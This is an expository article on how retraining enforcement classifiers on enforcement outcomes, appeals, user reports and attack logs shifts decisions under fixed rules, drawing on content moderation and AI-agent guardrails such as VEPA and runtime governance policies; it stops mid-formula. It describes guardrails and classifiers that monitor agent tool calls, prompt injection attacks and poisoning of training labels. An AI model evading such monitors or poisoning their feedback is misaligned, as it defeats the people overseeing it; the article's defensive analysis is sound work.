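# Feedback loops from retraining classifiers on enforcement outcomes and appeals

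## What does enforcement feed back into the classifier?

Social platforms take down posts, mail services filter spam, and companies that run AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software) block unwanted actions. Much of this enforcement is automatic, and a common design has two layers. A perception classifier, or classifier for short, is a learned model that turns raw content or a proposed action into a score or a category. A rule engine is software that applies fixed written rules, so the same inputs always give the same decision. For example, the classifier might score a post 0.93 for hate speech, and a rule might remove every post that scores 0.9 or above.

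Nobody can read the classifier the way anyone with access can read the rule, and the classifier changes as engineers retrain it, largely on material that earlier enforcement produced. This creates a feedback loop that can correct the system's mistakes or entrench them. Most of the evidence about this loop comes from content moderation, spam filtering and clinical prediction. Agent systems that also combine a rule with a classifier are newer, and much less has been documented about how their classifiers change over time.

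### The two layers, on a platform and around an agent

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how Facebook and Instagram separate prediction from enforcement. An AI model only predicts whether content is, for example, hate speech. "A separate system" then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

That prediction is usually a number. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate speech classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1. A threshold is the score at which a rule takes effect, and one classifier can have several. In this example, the platform automatically removes anything over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. A high threshold catches fewer items, most of them real violations, but misses violations about which the classifier was less confident; lowering it catches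 more violations but also more false positives, meaning permitted items treated as violations. TSPA adds that a platform may set the threshold by the rate of false positives it will accept or by how much its reviewers can handle, so a threshold does not always reflect a judgement about content.

For an AI agent, enforcement checks tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other programs to do things like send an email or move money. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a rule engine at a gateway outside the agent's code. The engine checks every call that passes through the gateway against rules that permit or forbid it. Many of these rules need no classifier, since they can check who is making the request, which tool is being called, whether someone approved a transfer first, or whether a running total is still under budget. But a rule can also run a classifier during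 the check and act on its score for unsafe content or an attempted attack.

*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a walk-through by a consultant (Jinno, 2026), includes one such rule in full. The rule forbids a call when the classifier's confidence that the prompt contains violence is greater than 0.2, the default value. It blocked an English death threat and allowed "hello". A second system under the same kind of rule received the same violent Japanese sentence four times and blocked it three times. Jinno guesses that the sentence's score was fluctuating around 0.2. Four trials are a small test, but they show that only the step from score to decision is deterministic. The same content can get different scores, even before any retraining.

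The two layers can also belong to different companies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that returns severity and confidence scores and lets the customer set the thresholds and choose whether to block, pass, retry or log.

Other agent systems arrange rules and classifiers differently. In Claude Code, a coding agent, written permission rules apply first, and then a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls that look safe proceed, risky ones are blocked, and if the agent keeps trying blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. Some rule layers use no learned score. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one that tracks how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another and uses declarative rules to block violations,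 independently of any model's reasoning. Retraining matters for a rule only if the rule uses a classifier's output.

### One item, from score to training set

Suppose an invented platform handles 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 violate its policy. Its rules sort them by score as follows.

| Score | What the rule does | Items | Violating | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Remove | 6,000 | 5,700 | 95% |
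| 0.6 to 0.9 | Send to review | 8,000 | 2,300 | about 29% |
| Below 0.6 | Allow | 986,000 | 2,000 | about 0.2% |

Precision, the share of actioned items that were violating, is 95% for automatic removal (5,700 out of 6,000). Recall, the share of violating items that the system actioned, is 57% for automatic removal alone. If the reviewers judged every item in their queue correctly, they would remove another 2,300 violations, raising recall to 80% and precision to a little over 96%. There would still be 300 false positives and 2,000 false negatives, which are violating items left up.

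The platform's staff could not fill in the whole table. They know how many items fell into each band and how reviewers judged the middle one. The table can include the 2,000 violations among the allowed items only because the example is invented.

For example, the rule sends a post that scores 0.72 to review. A reviewer decides that it violates the policy and removes it. The author appeals, a second reviewer disagrees with the first, and the platform restores the post. This reversal is called an overturn. The platform now has an enforcement outcome for the post, which is a record of what happened to it, including every later change. Engineers use that record to derive a label, the answer attached to an item for training. The sensible label here is "not violating", but a careless export that kept only the first verdict would produce the label "violating".

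At the next retraining, this post and others like it lower the classifier's scores for similar material. A similar post might then score 0.55. The rules haven't changed, but at that score they allow the post without review. If the original post had scored 0.3, it would have stayed up with no review, appeal or label to feed into retraining, an instance of what researchers call selective labels.

### What comes back, and what does not

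Four streams of data return from enforcement to training.

Flagged items are the largest group in most systems because the software produces them without human help. Each record holds the item, its score, the rule that fired and the action that followed, but not whether the action was right. In the example, the 300 permitted items that the platform removed have the same kind of record as the 5,700 violating ones. Desai, in *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity*, calls the labels from automatic approval and automatic enforcement noisy for this reason. Some platforms check the actions afterward. Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* describes reviewers who assess how often its moderation model shuts down game servers, and the company uses their findings to improve the model.

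Users also flag items, and their reports can catch violations that the classifier scored low. But a report only shows that somebody objected, and people object to things that break no rule. TSPA notes that users often do not fully understand the policy and that some have used false reports to harass others.

Reviewer labels are better because a trained person has compared the item with the written policy. In 2024 Meta said that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, and that it chooses what reviewers see first by how severe the potential harm is, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to be a violation. The estimate of likelihood comes at least partly from the classifier. Meta chose this order both for safety and to get more useful training data. It explained that when reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of their decisions were of little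 use for improving the technology.

Reviewer labels cover only items in the queue. In the example, reviewers label 8,000 items, under 1% of the total, and the violation rate among them is nearly thirty times the platform-wide rate. A single verdict also doesn't show how hard the case was. Roblox (2025) reports that its moderation pipeline addresses this by sending the same examples to several people. If at least 80% of their labels agree, Roblox infers that moderators can apply the policy consistently. If fewer agree, it assumes the policy or training may be confusing and makes revisions.

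In many agent systems, the closest thing to a reviewer is the user who clicks "allow" or "deny", and those clicks look like weak labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. It seems more likely that people stop reading the individual requests than that nearly all of them were fine, since 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. An approval given without reading the request records only that the user wanted to get on with the work.

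Appeals contribute cases in which the affected person disputed a decision and somebody looked again. Roblox adds overturned decisions to its dataset "to help our system get it right next time". Appeals are valuable for finding false positives because the author of a post has a reason to notice its removal. They reveal almost no false negatives, since nobody appeals to have their own violating post taken down. The 2,000 missed violations in the example therefore generate no appeals from their authors. With agents, false positives can also go unappealed. When Claude Code blocks an action, it redirects the agent towards a different approach, and a user who gets a finished task may never learn that there was a wrong decision to contest.

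Attack logs record attempts to get past the system. They come from red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf), outside researchers, and real incidents. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that attacks hiding instructions in the documents or tools an AI system uses are not a problem one can "solve" and then leave. According to a summary of that post on the news aggregator daily.dev, Google expands newly discovered attacks into synthetic training examples and retrains its classifiers on them, alongside fixed rules such as those that clean up web addresses. Roblox also trains on red-team samples and on examples written by language models.

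The labels in this stream are unusually clean because whoever built the attack knows what it is. But the log is missing attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing, as well as harmless requests that happen to resemble attacks. Outsiders generate the reports, appeals and attacks, and they can do so to mislead the next version of the classifier, a practice called poisoning.

### How much each source is worth

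In 2018, Freeman ranked the sources of labels at Facebook, with random human labelling at the top and user reports at the bottom. TSPA's guidance describes trained moderators as the most reliable labellers and, like Freeman, describes users as a less reliable source.

Any such ranking mixes two criteria, whether the label is correct and whether the item is typical of what the classifier will meet. A reviewer's verdict on a queued post is usually correct, but the post is usually not typical. User reports tend to do badly on both criteria. Human labels on randomly drawn items do well on both, which is a good reason to rank them first, but none of the four streams above supplies them, so a platform has to collect them separately.

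The invented platform might not label a random sample because doing so finds few violations for the effort. If people labeled 1,000 random items, they could expect to find about 10 violations, only 2 of them in the band that the platform's rules allow. The same effort spent on the review queue would find nearly 290. A team that needs violations to train on therefore has an obvious reason to use the queue, even though this biases the training data.

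### Which kind of loop this is

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops in automated decision systems by the part of the system that a decision affects. In the paper's notation, a model *f* turns an item's features *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and a threshold rule turns the prediction into a decision *d*. Typically, *d* = 1 if *ŷ* reaches the cutoff, and *d* = 0 otherwise. If the true outcome *y* is later observed, the pair (*x*, *y*) can be added to the data for the next round of training.

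A feedback loop is called an ML model feedback loop when the decision determines which pairs of features and outcomes enter the dataset. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and an employer learns about skill only from people it hired. If every pair entered the dataset regardless of the decision, the model would still change over time, but there would be no loop of this kind.

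Retraining on enforcement outcomes fits the definition, although the platform learns mostly about the items it suspected, whereas the lender learns about the applicants it accepted. In the running example, every item scored between 0.6 and 0.9 gets a human label. Items above 0.9 get one mainly when somebody appeals, and items below 0.6 rarely get one. Pagan and colleagues point out that the decision can shape the validation data too. A team that tests its new classifier only on reviewed items will not see how it performs on the rest.

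In their other four loops, decisions change who turns up (the sampling loop), what people are like (the individual loop), only what the system observes about people (the feature loop), or the result before anyone records it (the outcome loop). Several loops can run at once. Roblox found in experiments that notifications and time-outs in text chat cut filtered messages by 5%. This looks like an individual loop, in which users changed their behaviour and so changed the material on which Roblox could train next. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it.

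### Where the loop is documented

Platform companies are fairly explicit about updating their models. Roblox says that its systems continuously update their models as language and user behaviour change. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, says that people train the models, that Meta keeps evaluating each one after deployment and can refine it, and that the Community Standards themselves "aren't changing". That promise covers the published policy but not the thresholds that turn scores into removals, which Meta could change without changing the standards.

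The picture is more mixed for AI agents. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting agent safeguards after deployment, describes existing safeguards as largely fixed once in use. It calls retraining on newly collected failures a natural response, but one poorly suited to settings where failures are rare and feedback comes from occasional user reports. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also gives retraining a secondary role. When new attacks or confirmed errors come in, its designers mainly refine a human-readable list of user intents, and no such signal changes a live policy automatically. Roblox is exploring a similar approach, using rules generated from user reports to cover the time that training takes. In these designs, enforcement still feeds back into the system, but part of the change is made in text that a person can inspect. Google's classifiers for prompt injection are closer to the platform pattern,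 and the evidence from moderation and spam filtering is most likely to carry over to agent systems of that sort.

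## If the rules stay fixed, what changes when the classifier is retrained?

The decisions change, although the text of the rules does not. Let *f*ₜ be the classifier in use at time *t*, and let *R* be the fixed rule. The decision on an item *x* is then

*D*ₜ(*x*) = *R*(*f*ₜ(*x*)).

In the running example, *R* is the three-band rule with cutoffs at 0.6 and 0.9. *R* has no subscript because nobody edits it, but *D* has one because it changes with *f*. When engineers replace *f*ₜ with *f*ₜ₊₁, the decision on a post changes exactly when its old and new scores fall in different bands. A post whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.91 still comes down, while one that drops from 0.91 to 0.89 goes to a reviewer. A retraining that moved no post across either cutoff would change no decisions, but that is unlikely with a million items.

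Under a fixed rule, posts with the same score get the same treatment, and a higher score never leads to milder treatment. But retraining changes the scores, so the same post can be treated differently afterward.

### The same threshold, more removals

Suppose that after a retraining the platform automatically removes 7,500 posts out of the same million, where it used to remove 6,000. One ordinary cause is a change in the mix of the training data. A classifier that estimates probabilities learns partly from how common violations were in its training set. Call that share *q*. If *q* rises to *q*′ and nothing else changes, the classifier's odds for every item rise by the same factor:

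new odds = old odds × [*q*′/(1 − *q*′)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)].

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9. Suppose engineers add a batch of confirmed violations that raises the share of violations in the training set from 20% to 25%. This multiplies each post's odds by 4/3, so a post that used to score 0.871, with odds of 6.75, now has odds of 9 and scores 0.9. The posts that used to score between 0.871 and 0.9, 1,500 of them in this example, move from the review queue to automatic removal. At the lower threshold, posts that used to score between about 0.53 and 0.6 stayed up without review and now join the queue.

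The retrained classifier ranks the million items in the same order as before, so it is no better or worse at telling violating posts from permitted ones, and a test of the ranking alone would show no difference. But the set of posts scoring above the rule's threshold has changed even though the threshold has not, which is called threshold drift. To get back to the old 6,000 removals, the platform would have to change the rule by raising its threshold to about 0.923.

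Whether the extra removals do harm depends on how many of those posts violate the policy. If half of the 1,500 do, false positives among automatic removals rise from 300 to 1,050, and precision falls from 95% to 86%. Accurate reviewers would have removed the 750 violating posts anyway, so the platform gains only speed. If all 1,500 violate the policy, precision rises to 96%. The total is 7,500 removals in both cases, and it could also have reached 7,500 without retraining if users had posted more abuse. Someone looking at a dashboard that shows only the number of removals can't tell which of these happened.

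### The same accuracy, different mistakes

Overall accuracy can hide changes too. Take two versions of a classifier under a simpler rule that only removes or allows, and suppose that each version leads to the right decision on 99% of the million items. Each therefore gets 10,000 wrong. With only two possible decisions, the versions disagree on an item exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

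disagreements = 10,000 + 10,000 − 2 × (items that both get wrong).

If two versions of a classifier each mislabel 10,000 of the same million items, how often they disagree depends on how much their errors overlap. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20,000 items, or 2% of the total. If their errors were statistically independent, they would disagree on about 19,800. Real versions usually share much of their training data, so their errors probably overlap a good deal more than that.

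Two versions of a classifier can both be 99% accurate yet enforce the policy very differently. In an extreme case, one version allows everything, and is 99% accurate because only 1% of the items, or 10,000 posts, violate the policy. A version that removed all 10,000 violating posts along with 10,000 permitted ones would also be 99% accurate. If a platform replaced the first version with the second, it would go from removing nothing to removing 20,000 posts, half of them wrongly, with no change in accuracy.

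Churn is the set of items on which two versions lead to different decisions. When both versions are equally accurate, the update introduces as many mistakes as it fixes. The compatibility score, from a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, tracks the new mistakes by measuring the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version also gets right. In the worst case here, the score is 980,000 out of 990,000, or about 99%, even though 10,000 items that used to get the right decision now get the wrong one.

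Percentages of all traffic are therefore a poor guide. In the drift example, the 1,500 posts that crossed the removal threshold are only 0.15% of the items, but they increase automatic removals by a quarter.

### How much churn have researchers measured?

The arithmetic gives an upper limit on churn, but real systems may fall below it. No source examined here directly measures churn on a large moderation platform. The nearest evidence comes from general machine learning, medicine and a toxicity-scoring service.

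Microsoft's *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) compared versions of models across several architectures and datasets. New errors appeared even when the data had not shifted, because training involves random choices. Training on large, noisy datasets often reduced compatibility significantly even as accuracy rose. Where labels were systematically wrong, the new errors tended to follow the same pattern. This last result matters most for enforcement, because labels from user reports and automatic actions are noisy and their errors are unlikely to be random. If the result carries over, an update could improve average accuracy while performing worse on the topics or groups with the worst labels.

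Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured how often retraining flipped a model's predictions in a medical setting. They used four public datasets on type 1 diabetes, with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations, to predict which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. They split each dataset into six batches in order of time and retrained a simple model, logistic regression, as each batch arrived. Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped.

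They also compared models that performed almost equally well at the same stage. Those models disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions, far more than successive versions did. One likely reason is that successive versions shared much of their data and method. If so, low churn depends on engineers continuing to train in the same way. A team that switches to a new kind of model with the same test score might see many more decisions change than its past updates would suggest.

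The flips were not spread evenly across groups. The researchers counted predictions for a participant as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped across the retrainings. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones. Overall performance figures did not always show these differences.

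A platform still has reason to retrain. In the same study, models that were never updated scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-risk week above a random low-risk one. Models retrained on all past data reached 0.64 or 0.65 and were the most stable. Retraining on only the latest batch did little or nothing for average AUC and made performance fluctuate more. All of these models are weak, since random guessing scores 0.5, and a weak model probably has more cases near its threshold than a good spam filter does. The 7% is therefore not an estimate for moderation, but the comparison between ways of retraining seems more likely to apply there.

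The third case concerns scores that an outside company controls. Perspective API is a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, and researchers have used it widely to benchmark language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) examines how the service's frequent retraining affected those benchmarks. It reports that the distribution of scores changed significantly and that benchmarking the same models at different times led to different conclusions.

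A platform that applies a fixed rule to another company's scores, as customers of AWS's guardrail service do, is in the same position as those researchers. It sets a threshold of 0.9, but it does not decide when the scoring model changes. Pozzobon and colleagues found evidence that scores change, but they studied benchmarks, not enforcement, so they did not measure how many removals would change as a result.

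### Update opacity

An author whose post was removed on Tuesday might point to an identical post that stayed up the week before. A moderator can show her the rule, but the rule hasn't changed. The outcome changed because the retrained classifier scores this text 0.91 instead of 0.88, and probably nobody at the company can explain why the score rose.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot explain why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. Standard explanation tools describe only the current version, so they don't explain why its diagnosis differs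 from the earlier one.

One objection is that this holds machines to a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that an expert can answer questions about the change, that learning a little more rarely changes an expert's judgement dramatically, and that one expert affects far fewer cases than one model. The first reply seems especially strong for content moderation. When a platform rewrites its policy, it can publish the old and new wording side by side for people to argue about, but people can't compare two sets of model weights this way. The second reply is less secure, because human reviewers are inconsistent too, and his paper is a philosophical argument that does not measure whether reviewers or models vary more.

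The remedies Hatherley considers are all partial. Developers could publish an "update card" after each release that lists changes in performance and training data, but this would be too general to explain a single decision, and hard to keep up if updates came every other day. They could use tools to explain why two versions treated two real cases differently, but the explanations would only approximate the true reason. They could also aim for a high compatibility score, though this tends to give up some of the improvement that motivated the update. Measuring compatibility also requires an agreed right answer. Hatherley notes that medicine has no universally accepted test for sepsis. Borderline hate speech surely raises the same difficulty.

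His cases involve a professional who sees the output and decides what to do with it. Automatic enforcement has no such professional, so update opacity becomes a problem for the person appealing and for an auditor who wants to know why removals rose in March.

### What a deterministic policy guarantees for an agent

The same gap between rule and input appears in work on AI agents, where the argument for deterministic rules is especially explicit. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, start from the observation that an agent's violations often lie in a sequence of steps. Reading a customer database may be fine, and so may sending an email to someone outside the company, but doing one after the other may leak data. They therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next,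 and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The function returns a number π between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. An engine combines the numbers from all policies,

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

and uses thresholds on *v* to let the action pass, to pause it (for human approval, for example), or to block it.

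Kaptein and colleagues require each policy to be deterministic, mainly so that it can be audited. An auditor who has the recorded inputs can then recompute the result. If the same inputs could produce different outputs, the same sequence of steps might pass on one run and fail on the next, and nobody could verify a log or make guarantees about compliance. Many developers instead use one language model to judge another. Kaptein and colleagues allow this, but they treat the judge's output as one more step in the agent's history, which a policy can then evaluate.

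This is a good argument for making the function deterministic, but it does not cover how the inputs are produced. One of their example policies blocks an agent from using personal data unless a check for personal data appears earlier in the sequence. The policy can confirm that the check ran, but not that its answer was right. Another policy scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, and relies on the data already having a sensitivity level. If a classifier assigns those levels, retraining it could change the policy's output on an identical task, even though the policy function is still deterministic. An auditor could still reproduce last month's decision from last month's logged labels, but could not predict today's decision on the same task from the policy alone.

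The formula for *v* can also magnify small shifts. If ten policies each return 0.05, *v* is 0.40. If a retrained classifier that feeds all ten raises each to 0.08, *v* becomes 0.57, and an engine set to block at 0.5 now blocks an action it used to let through. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can combine to block an action that no single policy would block. They call calibration the central open problem, meaning that a score of 0.7 should correspond to a 70% chance of a violation. In the product they describe, from a company where two of them work, the scores express how serious a concern is, not yet how likely a violation is. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

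Most policies in practice will probably be yes-or-no checks on the agent's history, such as whether a person has approved the action or whether the agent has exceeded a maximum number of steps. Where software records those facts directly, retraining a classifier doesn't affect these checks.

### VEPA

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about where the guarantee of a formal rule begins. It describes a guardrail, a layer that allows or refuses an agent's actions. A language model first reads the raw record of what the agent is doing and fills in a structured form with fields such as the actor, data, recipient and tool. Fixed code then applies symbolic rules to the completed form, which the paper calls a typed event. For example, one rule refuses any action that would send confidential data to an external recipient.

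The outcome for a given typed event is deterministic, and anyone can reproduce it. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the model that fills in the form can make mistakes and that an attacker might influence it, so they don't claim that the whole system is deterministic. In the notation above, the parser is *f* and the symbolic rules are *R*. If a new parser marks a budget spreadsheet as "public" where the old one marked it "confidential", the rule about external recipients no longer applies to the spreadsheet, even though the rule itself hasn't changed.

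VEPA kept its advantage over other guardrails when tested with a different parser. But the whole test used that parser, so the rules developed alongside it. The test therefore does not measure how many decisions would flip if a company replaced the parser and kept the rules it had already learned.

VEPA also differs from the running example in that its rules are not fixed. After each batch of events, the system receives feedback on some of its decisions. A language model then proposes adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules. A deterministic checker rejects any set of rules that is malformed or could both allow and refuse the same event. The system chooses among the remaining candidates by balancing fixing recent failures against preserving decisions that were already correct.

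A new rule still has no effect until the system's median estimate of its error rate is 5% or less. The system bases this estimate on past events that the rule would have covered. Reaching the threshold takes at least 13 supporting examples if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule. The test is less strict than it sounds, because a median of 5% leaves an even chance that the true error rate is higher, and because some of the supporting examples may have inspired the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

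All this learning is limited to the fields already on the form. VEPA can respond to a new attack that shows up as a new combination of those fields, such as an unfamiliar tool handling confidential data without authorisation. If recognising the attack requires a concept the form doesn't cover, no rule can express it until people add a field for it.

The experiments used 3,293 examples of recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks. By the final round, active rules covered between 80% and 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. On a stream that mixed all three, VEPA reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the events its rules covered, compared with 0.80 for LiSA. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over "allow" and "refuse". With 10% of the feedback labels flipped at random, VEPA scored 0.81, against 0.77 for the best adaptive language-model guardrail. When the researchers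 corrupted only feedback about prompt injection, its lead narrowed, with VEPA scoring 0.83 and the strongest alternative 0.81.

The most useful measure of churn is the regression rate, the share of previously correct decisions that became wrong after updates. Even VEPA, which is explicitly designed to preserve its correct decisions, had a rate of 3.8%, and its changes came from readable rules, not from a classifier. The rate was 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER, an older rule-learning method that the researchers retrained from scratch each round.

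### When the response is learned as well

Meta has gone further on Facebook and Instagram by using a learned system to choose the response. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) describe this system, PRO, in *Predictive Response Optimization* and tested it against scraping, the automated copying of user data. For each suspicious account, PRO predicts how much abuse would continue and how much burden would fall on legitimate users under each available action, such as showing a CAPTCHA, forcing a new login, disabling the account or doing nothing. It combines these predictions using weights and picks the action with the best result, with some randomness so that it also tries actions whose effects are still uncertain. A separate controller adjusts the weights to keep the burden within limits that the business sets, and the prediction models can retrain every day on the results of PRO's own actions.

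This study is useful here because its comparison group used fixed rules while engineers kept retraining the classifiers during the experiment. A representative rule on Instagram disabled an account if any of several automation classifiers scored it above a cutoff, and otherwise did nothing. Both groups used the same retrained classifiers, so the difference between the groups came from how the system chose its response.

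On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, PRO cut scraping by 59% over 14 days without reducing the number of days that accounts were active. On Facebook, it cut scraping by 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to Facebook's more sophisticated rules, which also used factors such as account age, and to having put less effort into tuning PRO there. The 59% reduction therefore partly reflects how crude Instagram's rule was, and PRO may improve much less on a well-designed fixed rule.

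Under a fixed rule, a platform keeps using a response that has broken or become less effective until a person notices and edits the rule, however often engineers retrain the classifier. PRO adjusted its choices without such an edit in two incidents. In the first, engineers introduced a bug into an identity check that asked people for photos of their faces, which left some accounts stuck. Two days after the bug was observed, PRO had stopped choosing that check, though no one had changed its settings. In the second, PRO was choosing a new warning screen 13% of the time. A month later, after some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, the figure had dropped to 4%.

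The drawback is that PRO optimizes only what its metrics capture. When it appeared to be treating people who used Instagram through a mobile browser too harshly, engineers had to add a metric for those users. Their active days then rose by 68%, according to a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Wilson and colleagues also identify legitimate "power users" whose activity looks automated. They are so few that treating them badly hardly affects the overall metrics, so the optimization does little to prevent it. A written exemption could protect such a group of any size.

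### Is the retrained system adaptive?

PRO is plainly adaptive. It is less clear whether a fixed rule applied to a retrained classifier also counts as adaptive, and the answer affects how much the fixed rule should reassure us.

The case against calling the system "adaptive" is that it doesn't change between updates. Once engineers have released *f*ₜ, the decision function *D*ₜ is fixed until the next release, however many times a spammer probes it. It has no goals or plans, and it doesn't experiment as PRO does. Changes come in batches, which people can hold back with release tests and version pinning (keeping a chosen version in service until someone approves another). On this view, the system is a series of ordinary programs, and "adaptive" suggests a kind of agency that none of them has.

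The case in favour looks at the whole series. Engineers train each new classifier to minimise its errors on a dataset, and that dataset records what happened after the previous version's decisions. If *S*(*D*ₜ) stands for the labelled data that the current decisions produce, then

*f*ₜ₊₁ = Train(*S*(*D*ₜ)), and so *D*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(Train(*S*(*D*ₜ))).

When the classifier is retrained, its next decisions depend on the results of its previous ones. A spammer's wording may score 0.4 this month and 0.95 next month because enough people reported it. From the spammer's perspective, the system has responded, even though no one edited a rule. Like a thermostat, the classifier can adjust to the effects of its own actions without having any goals.

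Each version of a classifier is fixed while it is in use, but retraining can change how the system treats people over time. Hatherley distinguishes occasional updating, done when someone notices a problem, from a continuous loop of monitoring, data collection and retraining. The closer a platform is to the continuous loop, the less it helps to know that each version is fixed. The fixed version matters for auditing one decision, but the loop, and particularly its objective, matters more for predicting how the system will treat people next year.

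The retrained classifier's objective is to agree with its labels, which is easy to overlook because nobody writes it into the rules. PRO, by contrast, has explicit measures of abuse and cost, and people at Meta can argue about the weights. If the labels reflect the written policy well, retraining should bring the classifier's decisions closer to that policy. Otherwise, retraining will move the decisions towards whatever the labels do reflect, even though the written rules haven't changed.

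## Which cases never receive a label?

Enforcement labels come from a small and unusual part of the traffic. In the running example, the rules remove or send to review 14,000 of the million items. Of those, 8,000 (57%) violate the policy, compared with 1% of all items. The other 986,000, including the 2,000 missed violations, stay up without review.

The thresholds in the rules therefore determine both what happens to an item and whether engineers ever find out what it was, although nobody wrote them for the second purpose.

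### How a blind spot survives retraining

Suppose some users adopt a new slang term for harassing people, and the classifier scores posts containing it at about 0.3, so they stay up without labels. The next training set contains plenty of harassment but no examples that use the term, so the retrained classifier still scores these posts at about 0.3. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same threshold filters every new batch.

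This can still correct itself. The slang may resemble something reviewers did label, a user may report a post, or random variation in training may push a few posts above 0.6. The classifier can then improve quickly, since each labelled post raises the scores of similar posts and brings more of them into the queue. Blind spots are most likely to last when the posts resemble nothing in the labelled data and nobody reports them, such as posts in a closed group whose members all approve of them.

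A test limited to labelled items would not reveal the problem, since it would show recall of 100% instead of the true 80%. The underlying difficulty, according to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), is that the data for judging a new system were collected under the system that people want to improve.

The enforcement records can't show how wrong the 100% figure might be. If none of the 986,000 allowed items violates the policy, recall is 100%. If all of them do, recall is 8,000 out of 994,000, or 0.8%. Nobody believes either extreme, but the evidence against them comes from outside the records.

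### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Selective labels exist only for some items because earlier decisions determined which ones anyone examined. In bail decisions, a common example, a court can observe whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done.

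Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes about diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers had checked only in patients selected for a definitive follow-up test. It also cites later studies that found the same bias in training labels and in estimates of how well a model would perform in use.

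Statisticians can often correct for an unrepresentative sample, but only under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two that allow an exact answer. One is that labels are "missing at random", meaning that among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case has a label is unrelated to what its correct label would be. The other is overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. Without such conditions, the data may support only a range of answers.

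Missing labels tend to be a problem in court data because judges' decisions depend partly on things they see in the courtroom that no dataset records. A threshold rule acts only on the score, which the platform has on file, but it leaves no overlap between the scores it sends to review and those it doesn't. An item that scores 0.3, below the threshold, has no chance of reaching a reviewer through the rule, and reweighting the examined items cannot make up for a group in which nobody examined anything. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when decisions used no unrecorded information.

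Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this problem, called contraction, that relies on differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can see how those defendants behave and use the lenient judge's cases to test an algorithm that would release fewer people than that judge did. A single rule engine offers no such comparison because it treats every post that scores 0.3 the same way. That consistency is much of the reason for having a fixed rule, but it also means that nobody sees what a different decision would have revealed.

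### Apple tasting

The theory of learning from one-sided feedback is older than the name "selective labels". In the standard online model, a learner sees an item, accepts or rejects it, and then learns the right answer in either case. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a variant in which the learner gets the answer only after accepting, just as someone sorting apples can find out whether one is bad only by tasting it.

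On a moderation platform, tasting means sending a post to review. A spam filter instead gets labels mostly from the messages it delivers, because people read their inbox and can report spam there. They rarely check the spam folder, so good messages hidden there seldom receive a label.

Losing half of the feedback can be expensive in the worst case. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that a learner that uses no randomness can still learn under these conditions, with a number of mistakes over *T* items of order at most

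√(*L* · *T* · log *T*).

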